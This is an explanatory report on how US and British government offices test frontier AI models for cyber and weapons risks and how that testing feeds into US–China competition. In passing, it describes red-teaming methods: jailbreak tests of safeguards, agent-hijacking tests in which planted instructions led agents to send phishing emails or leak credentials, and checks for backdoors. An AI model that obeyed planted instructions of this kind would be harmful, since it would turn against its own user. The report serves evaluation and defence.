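# Government testing of frontier AI for national-security risk, and US–China competition

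## What government testing of frontier AI is, and where China comes in

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, for abilities that matter to national security, mainly hacking and helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the United States, the civilian office that does this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Private companies build the models, and neither office can compel them to hand one over before public release.

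US officials began this testing in 2023 and 2024 mainly as a safety measure, but competition with China has since become one of its declared purposes. CAISI now tests both American and Chinese models to measure the gap between them, and its findings can inform decisions about which technology may be exported. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements would give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". NIST's announcement of its first such agreements, in August 2024, contained no similar phrase.

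How much the tests influence decisions is disputed. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, describes CAISI as an office with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but one that officials and companies have no legal duty to listen to.

### Ability and safeguards

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) This definition sets no fixed technical threshold, so a model drops out of the frontier as better ones arrive, and a Chinese model enters it as soon as it scores close enough to the best. An executive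 order of June 2026 created a narrower official label, "covered frontier model". The label depends only on cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models get it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a set of tasks and the tools it needs, then count how many tasks it completes. A hacking task might use a program with a known flaw, and the model passes if it finds the flaw and gets in. Testers don't want to carry a weapons task through to the end, so they ask the model questions and test it on harmless parts of the process. Biden's memorandum named four abilities for the government to look for before a model's release: aiding offensive cyber operations, speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons,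 carrying out malicious behavior autonomously, and automating the creation of other models that can do these things.

A high score on such tasks is only indirect evidence of danger. For weapons, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the best alternative. A model that recites dangerous chemistry may provide little uplift if the same information is in any university library.

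Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and evaluators test them separately. They send the model requests it should refuse, often inside a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer anyway), and count how many it answers. In 2025, CAISI ran such tests on American models and on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also tested agent hijacking, in which the tester plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over login credentials in a simulated environment. Hijacking endangers the agent's own user, rather than the people a user wants to harm with a jailbreak.

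Safeguards also make a model's ability harder to measure. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on that task, as does a model that cannot write it. To tell the two apart, testers want a version with the safeguards turned down or off, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply one. For nuclear tests, Biden went further and told the Energy Department to examine models largely unmodified and also, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected material that can raise performance. Elicitation is the general name for using tools, prompts, computing budget or removed safeguards to draw out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is and, if the model is Chinese, also makes China look further behind.

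The distinction between a model's abilities and its safeguards also matters when assessing a rival state, because safeguards belong to a particular product. If an American model refuses to plan an attack on a power grid, that is no evidence that a Chinese model of equal ability would refuse, or that a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy would leave the safeguards in place. A model is essentially its weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it, which may remove the safeguards. An assessment of what an adversary could do with a model therefore has to start from the model's abilities, and a good result on refusals offers only limited reassurance.

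### Who does the testing

In the October 2024 memorandum Biden divided the American work by subject and by secrecy.

| Body | Risks it was to test for | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department (now CAISI) | Cyber, biological, chemical; models acting on their own | Unclassified |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological | Classified and unclassified |
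| Energy Department pilot project, with expertise from Homeland Security | Chemical and biological | Classified |

Secrecy in this testing is partly practical. To check whether a model has a weapon design right, a tester needs the correct answer, which for nuclear weapons is restricted by law. The White House memorandum therefore provided for nuclear tests that use restricted data and classified threat information. For chemical and biological tests, it took the unusual precaution of requiring agencies to plan how to keep their evaluations from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". To the Chinese government, a US government laboratory that draws weapons advice out of a model may look much like one working on weapons.

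Biden made the Commerce office the hub for this testing. Other agencies were to send it their test results within 30 days, subject to classification rules, and the government was to warn developers through it when a model could do serious harm. The office also had to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found and whether the testing methods were good enough. The military and the spy agencies, not the Commerce office, judge whether a model suits their own use.

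In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a standing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop evaluation methods together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which people play the attacker to find a system's weak points. The subjects included "conventional military capabilities", which goes well beyond accidents and terrorism. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part.

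The 2024 outline has held up fairly well. CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations, though its newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the June 2026 order gave the NSA a central role in a classified cyber benchmark. CAISI cannot issue regulations. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* reasonably points out that CAISI's evaluations could still prompt others to regulate if they expose risks that existing rules can cover.

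In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek under the older name.

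Britain concentrates the work in UK AISI, the government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI, which also lacks direct regulatory powers. Transformer nonetheless credits it with more influence inside government than CAISI has, because it feeds into the work of regulators and partners with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Some of that influence comes from its leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The British and American offices have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, so an American company may deal with both over the same model.

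### From the AI Safety Institute to the AI Action Plan

The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within NIST after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as collaborative research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute would work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both agreements remain in place in renegotiated form.

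On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the National Security Memorandum. He instructed the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and subject to the companies' cooperation. Throughout the memorandum, he cited rivalry with other states as a reason to protect the industry and have the government adopt AI faster. He warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and directed agencies to guard American AI secrets against foreign intelligence services. But none of the tasks listed for the institute singled out foreign models for testing.

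That changed on June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the guise of national security. The institute's duties still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, now described as "demonstrable risks". Biden had also instructed that voluntary testing cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, where appropriate, but the new list of duties has no equivalent. It also doesn't mention models acting on their own, although the risks it names are only examples.

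Most of the additions concern other countries. Lutnick told CAISI to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. He also told it to check adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden features that give an outsider control or access, and to represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. The Commerce Department listed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, among the offices CAISI would work with.

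The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on July 23 and repeated Lutnick's wording about adversary systems and international competition almost exactly. Later official statements credit the plan with the instruction to evaluate Chinese models, but the Commerce Department had given that instruction seven weeks earlier. The plan placed frontier testing in its chapter on international diplomacy and security, directly after recommendations on export controls. It also added a new rationale for testing, arguing that because the United States leads, the dangers its best models show today are probably "a preview" of what its adversaries will have "in the near future".

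This argument connects the two halves of CAISI's work. If it holds, a test of an American model is also a forecast of what Chinese models will be able to do, and a test of a Chinese model shows how soon. The argument holds only while American developers keep their lead, and only for abilities that Chinese developers go on to reproduce. It has little to do with safeguards, since a rival would not have to copy those. Much also depends on how long "near future" is, because three months' warning gives a hospital or a power company far less time to prepare than two years' warning.

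The plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, and to examine adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including their use in critical infrastructure. The White House also wanted agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep up. A separate passage, which Steptoe quotes, directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish as appropriate. CAISI's first large report on a Chinese developer covered political slant, hacking ability and resistance to misuse, although a test for the first does not measure the other two.

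### Four purposes

Official texts tend to give several reasons for testing without separating them. When the institute announced TRAINS, for example, it cited managing risks to public safety and, a few lines later, maintaining American leadership and preventing adversaries "from misusing American innovation to undermine national security". Statements like this combine at least four purposes for testing, which call for different tests and different degrees of secrecy.

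When the concern is danger to the public, the government may want to know before a company releases a model whether an amateur could use it to make a toxic agent. Testers then need the version without safeguards, to see what information the model can provide, and the version that will go on sale, because that is the one an amateur would use. The individual questions and answers should stay secret, since some of them are instructions for making such agents, but the overall findings can be shared. Biden's memorandum required the institute to share its findings, along with suitable fixes, with the developer and the White House before deployment, and there is a case for telling the public too. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and use it to set standards.

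Testing can give defenders a head start if it happens early enough. The June 2026 order invites developers to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The useful test for this purpose runs the strongest available model against software that people use and lists the flaws it finds, which helps defenders more than a score does. The list has to stay secret until the flaws are repaired, but it also has to reach the people who will repair them, many of whom work in private companies. The order therefore includes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, assigned to the Treasury, the NSA and two other cyber offices, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

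Testing to find out where China stands has little to do with danger and requires a fair comparison, in which both sides' models face the same tasks under the same conditions. For its DeepSeek report of September 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. It also compared what the models cost to use and how widely people had adopted them, which would be irrelevant in a search for weapons risks. The private questions must stay private, or developers could train on them, but the government can publish the results and may have its own reasons for wanting to. Lutnick greeted this report with the words "American AI dominates". Because a published comparison can serve as advertising as well as measurement, readers have good reason to look at which models it included.

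Comparing American and Chinese models requires access to both, which may explain why NIST connects its agreements with American companies to international competition. Testers can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. The best American models are closed, but by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that remained unreleased. This access lets the government compare China's best public models with America's best unreleased ones, which outsiders cannot do. CAISI's agreements do not give it access to Chinese companies' unreleased models.

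The remaining purpose is to keep a capability from rivals. Biden's memorandum calls what needs guarding "critical technical artifacts". These are information, such as a model's weights, that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use the model's abilities. Suppose officials are deciding whether foreigners may use a new American model that is very good at hacking. They need to compare it with the best model a rival already has, and to judge how easily the rival could copy it, for instance by training its own model on the new model's answers (distillation). If a Chinese open-weight model can already do the same things, a ban would make American companies lose customers without denying China anything, even if the American model is dangerous. Secrecy is strictest for this kind of test, because competitors can learn what is worth attempting just from hearing that a model can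 do something new. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, and according to Transformer the results had little effect on the outcome.

These purposes can call for conflicting responses to the same finding. Suppose CAISI discovered that an unreleased model could break into a common hospital records system. An official concerned with protecting the public would want to tell the developer at once and the public before long. The hospitals and their software supplier would need the details immediately. An official concerned with China might want to tell as few people as possible, and would be especially reluctant to tell foreign hospitals. Someone tracking the race would mainly want to know whether DeepSeek's latest model could do it too. The agreements of May 2026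 allow for all of these purposes. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and the uses that NIST lists range from voluntary product improvements to knowledge of the competition. A company that lends CAISI a model for a safety check is therefore providing information to several groups within the government that have different interests in the result.

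## Getting access to a model before its release

A government that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the company that built it, and in the United States the company can refuse. US officials can request access in two ways. CAISI signs a separate agreement with each developer, covering a range of risks. Since June 2026, a presidential order has provided a second route, which covers only models with strong hacking ability and gives the NSA the leading role.

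### The agreements with five developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then, it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major frontier developers in the US, although that leaves out Meta.

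The agreements let CAISI test a company's models before and after public release. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced safeguards, so presumably some don't, or don't every time. The count of more than 40 completed evaluations appears to include models that were already on sale, and NIST gives no breakdown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often CAISI received an unreleased model, without its safeguards, early enough for the developer to act on the results.

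Testing can also take place in classified settings. Secret answer keys can't leave those settings, so the testers need the model, or a secure connection to it, on site.

Besides providing a model for testing, Microsoft will work with government scientists to probe its systems for unexpected behavior and to develop shared datasets and testing workflows, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. It has signed a similar agreement with UK AISI. Microsoft's help should save the testers time, since its engineers know the product best. But a company that helps build a test also knows what is in it, and could train its next model to do well on it.

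In May 2026 CAISI had no permanent legal status. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, Tom's Hardware reports, but Congress had passed none. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement to give CAISI access to its models survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still pending when CAISI announced the agreement's updated terms.

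### Executive Order 14409

The second route grew out of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that by late April the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the NSA was using it even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA's British counterparts got Mythos through UK AISI, a civilian testing office.

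In May, officials disagreed over who should lead AI testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump signed the AI executive order on June 2, after a postponement in May reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

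Trump largely sided with the NSA on cyber testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting officials who include the national cyber director and the head of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the process, but Trump didn't name it among those the director must consult on a particular model.

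A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The developer decides when to release the model to the public. The order has no rule for what happens if the developer and the government disagree about a partner, or if testers find a serious problem near the end of the access period.

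*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that this lets an intelligence agency help decide which outside organizations get privileged access to the most capable models. The objection has some merit, because a place on the list has commercial as well as security value. For example, a bank with early access can repair its software before a rival that has to wait.

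Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But although a company can decline to hand over its model, it can't opt out of the NSA's benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the NSA may not tell it the result. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the test that decides their label. However, the NSA can't benchmark a model it can't run, so before release the label also depends on the developer's cooperation.

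*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the result as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". One reason to agree is that the bar on licensing applies only to that section of the order, and Trump left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Those powers include the export controls that the administration used to make Anthropic suspend access to its models in 2026.

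### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites. The 30 days in the signed order may not measure the same interval, because they end when the trusted partners get the model, which can be long before the public does. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners while withholding it from everyone else. If a model is released that way, the government could get it 30 days before the partners and months before the public.

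Competition with China is the most likely reason for the cut, but the evidence is circumstantial. It explains why a shorter window would appeal to the White House, but doesn't show what officials said to each other about the draft. Trump began the order by refusing to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation, and gave "global AI dominance" as a goal, without mentioning China. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) argues that he wanted to keep American developers close to Washington without slowing them down while Chinese rivals were moving fast. In April, Alibaba and DeepSeek had both released new open-weight models. DeepSeek then made a discount permanent, so output from its V4-Pro cost less than a thirtieth as much as output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An American company with competitors like that would not welcome a three-month wait.

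Later statements are more explicit, though they concern a general slowdown. In September, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejected a pause in developing advanced models because other countries would continue while the United States backed away, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. How much ground the United States could lose during a 30-day wait depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are.

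### The framework of August 2026

The agencies' 60-day deadline was August 1. A White House official said they had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House declined to publish it, and it was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore know little about its contents beyond what Trump's order required and a few details from officials and unnamed sources. The think tank IAPS had identified the definition of a covered model as a consequential question that Trump left unanswered, and the definition that now exists is classified.

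In early August, the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Semafor reports that people familiar with the plans told Politico the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and leave out lower-cost ones.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or cut off a customer after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release should be most useful for open-weight models. The exemption affects only those strong enough to cross the NSA's threshold, because weaker models would escape coverage anyway. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that small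 models can't yet find vulnerabilities on their own, but that doesn't justify exempting the stronger ones.

Competition with China is a better explanation for the exemption. On the day the developers heard about it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot already offer capable open-weight models at low prices, and neither has to wait for a US government review. An American competitor that had to wait would start at a disadvantage. If this was the reasoning, the White House accepted a gap in its testing to compete with China.

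It is also unclear how much of the program was running by the end of the summer. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he didn't name the companies involved or disclose whether any had shared an unreleased system, and that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operational. He apparently meant all models on the commercial market, most of which the NSA could obtain after release like any other customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

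### Why officials want a model early

The best evidence for early access is that it has helped companies find and fix security flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners under a restricted program called Project Glasswing. R&D World reports that in the first month, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Across all the partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

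Anthropic achieved this without a 30-day government window, so the figures support early access for defenders more than for the government. Officials could help more defenders get access. Trump's order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and a company choosing 50 partners would probably overlook most of these organizations. Still, if patching had been the government's first concern in April, CISA would probably have had Mythos before the NSA did.

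According to Defense One, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness is the first step in breaking in, but the officials did not describe an actual attack. In a June 5 memorandum, Trump told intelligence and defense agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. The columnist at Semafor thinks the framework's real use is to provide a head start in hacking and defense, and that this is a good reason to keep it private.

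Most of this work doesn't need an unreleased model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and federal customers could use it through an approved government service in August. The NSA's larger problem may be keeping the access it has. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's dispute with Anthropic over export controls.

Officials most often talk about review, meaning a check for dangers before a model spreads, but they have achieved less with it. Neither the CAISI agreements nor the June order gives testers the power to hold a model back, so they can only warn the developer. The order covers only hacking, so pre-release review for biological and chemical weapons still depends on CAISI's agreements. Reviews may also be too short to identify the risks, which the Congressional Research Service lists as one way the voluntary program could fail.

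Understanding the US–China competition is a stated purpose of the CAISI agreements but not of the June order, whose framework would be poorly suited to it. The framework excludes open-weight models, so it can't show officials how American ones compare with Chinese ones. For closed models, access before release does let the government learn sooner how far ahead American companies are. So far, the evidence that officials use it this way is mostly their own statement that they intend to.

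### What a developer risks

Theft is the most serious worry for a company, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product. The danger depends on how the government uses the model. According to Defense One, Kosiba's word "access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government environment, or receives access for testing the security of classified networks. The weights can stay on the company's own servers in the first case, but the second creates another copy to guard from foreign spies. If the testers have asked for a version without safeguards, that copy is also more dangerous than any model on sale.

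The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. This could undermine the order's promise to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. Testing through a service run by the company reduces this risk, but testers may not want a private firm to see which attacks they try.

Companies can also reveal trade secrets when they answer officials' questions. Officials can test what a model can do just by putting questions to it, but to understand why it can do those things, they may want to know how the company built it. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attack tests. Companies will also need staff with security clearances to deal with a classified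 evaluation, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden.

The same lawyers advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans and warn customers to expect possible delays. The actual delay could be much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a company could give the government access while it finishes its own testing. The order does not require the company to wait for the government's findings. The period would delay a release most if the model were finished and nothing else were holding it up.

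Trump's order includes terms that address these worries. Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and the 30-day limit restrains delay. But under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or some other law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have seen a draft of the detailed terms, and the White House says it is talking to many more companies. Small developers outside those talks have no published terms to read.

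Refusing also has drawbacks. Levi and colleagues find no penalty for it in the order, but they warn that a company that does not take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early federal help with cybersecurity, or becoming a trusted partner for another company's model. For a company that sells to the government, this could matter more than a few weeks' delay.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

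Through the autumn of 2026 the administration still favored voluntary promises. On September 29 the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord calling for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks of their models. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It included Meta, which CAISI's May agreements did not, but a promise of outside review doesn't necessarily give the government access to a model for testing.

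Five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton to coordinate AI policy, with 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton wants AI companies to report incidents and is considering making that mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such reports would arrive only after an incident. Clayton's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has gone further towards testing. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, and suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Like Clayton, he opposes a broad slowdown because adversaries would continue, but that concern has little bearing on a test that runs while a developer prepares its launch.

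Cairncross has a different argument against compelling companies to provide access. He told the August conference that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. This is a fair argument against writing particular test questions or scores into law, but a law could require companies to provide access and let the testers change the tests as often as they like.

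Advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause want such an obligation. In a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Congress already had several proposals, which differ on who would get access to the model.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What the government could require |
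|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (House) | Not settled by the requirement alone | Evaluation of certain models before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Independent verification organizations | Published information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | Proof of reasonable precautions against harm |

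*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's requirements. The bill could require testing without giving the government any early access to models, because independent organizations would do the verification. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing.

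The Senate draft would go furthest towards government testing, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also discussing letting the government block models it considers unsafe, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws, whereas the groups behind the letter want states to remain free to go beyond the federal rules. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

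A law requiring developers to provide access would bring in few additional companies, because the main closed-model developers already cooperate. It would have more effect on the terms of access. At present, a developer can submit a weaker version of its model, submit it late, or withdraw when it has the most to hide. A law could also protect companies with confidentiality duties enforceable in court, which the June order does not provide. However, it could not force a Chinese developer to give Washington a model before release.

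The November elections improved the prospects for such a law. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, was reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. She might go ahead without Obernolte.

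Trump remains the main obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, and on election night he vowed to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes.

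## Testing a US model for cyber and weapons capabilities

Once a government has a model, its testers have to turn a concern about it into something they can measure. They decide which attacker and harm to test for, choose tasks that represent that harm, get the model to perform at its full ability, compare the result with a baseline, and set the score that should trigger action. A poor choice at any step can invalidate the result, even if the testers do everything else well.

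### The steps of an evaluation

In The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's hacking tests, the model plays an attacker who has already got into a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected internal database. For this test, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network that models can attack without harming a real company.

The attack has 32 steps. The model has to map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, so a model can get credit for partial progress. UK AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, smaller puzzles in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had completed any at that level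 before April 2025. But UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that each puzzle tests specific skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of connected steps.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers connect it to a computer loaded with standard hacking tools. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next command. The testers also limit the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model can process that much text at once, so software condenses the earlier work as the attempt goes on.

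For a baseline, AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. This shows how hard the task is, but not how much uplift the model provides. The most direct way to measure uplift is to run a trial in which a random half of the participants get the model. Such a trial takes much more time and money than running the model alone.

The last step is to decide which test results should prompt action. The government's threshold for hacking is classified, but OpenAI publishes one. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave OpenAI a lot of room for judgment. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra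 had reached this level, and a month later it rated the model Critical.

Testers should set the threshold before they see the score. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends that agencies write down the results they expect in advance, then compare the actual results with them. The paper is about testing whether models the government uses are reliable and controllable, but the advice applies just as well to testing for cyber and weapons capabilities. Once the score is known, a company with a launch date or an official worried about losing ground to China has a reason to raise the threshold.

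### Novices, criminals and states

A model's risk to national security depends heavily on which attacker uses it, because the same model can greatly help one attacker and barely help another. Suppose a model can walk a beginner through an attack on a known software flaw. Many more people could then carry out that attack, but a Chinese state hacking unit would gain very little, since its staff can already do it.

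A state unit would gain more from a model that finds flaws its experts would have missed, or that finishes a week of their work overnight. The number of skilled people probably limits how many operations such a unit can run, so time saved on one target can go to the next. A criminal gang can often look for an easier victim, so saving expert time on difficult targets may be worth less to it. The baseline for comparison also differs, because a novice without the model would use a search engine, while a state unit would still have trained staff, its own tools and the best Chinese models.

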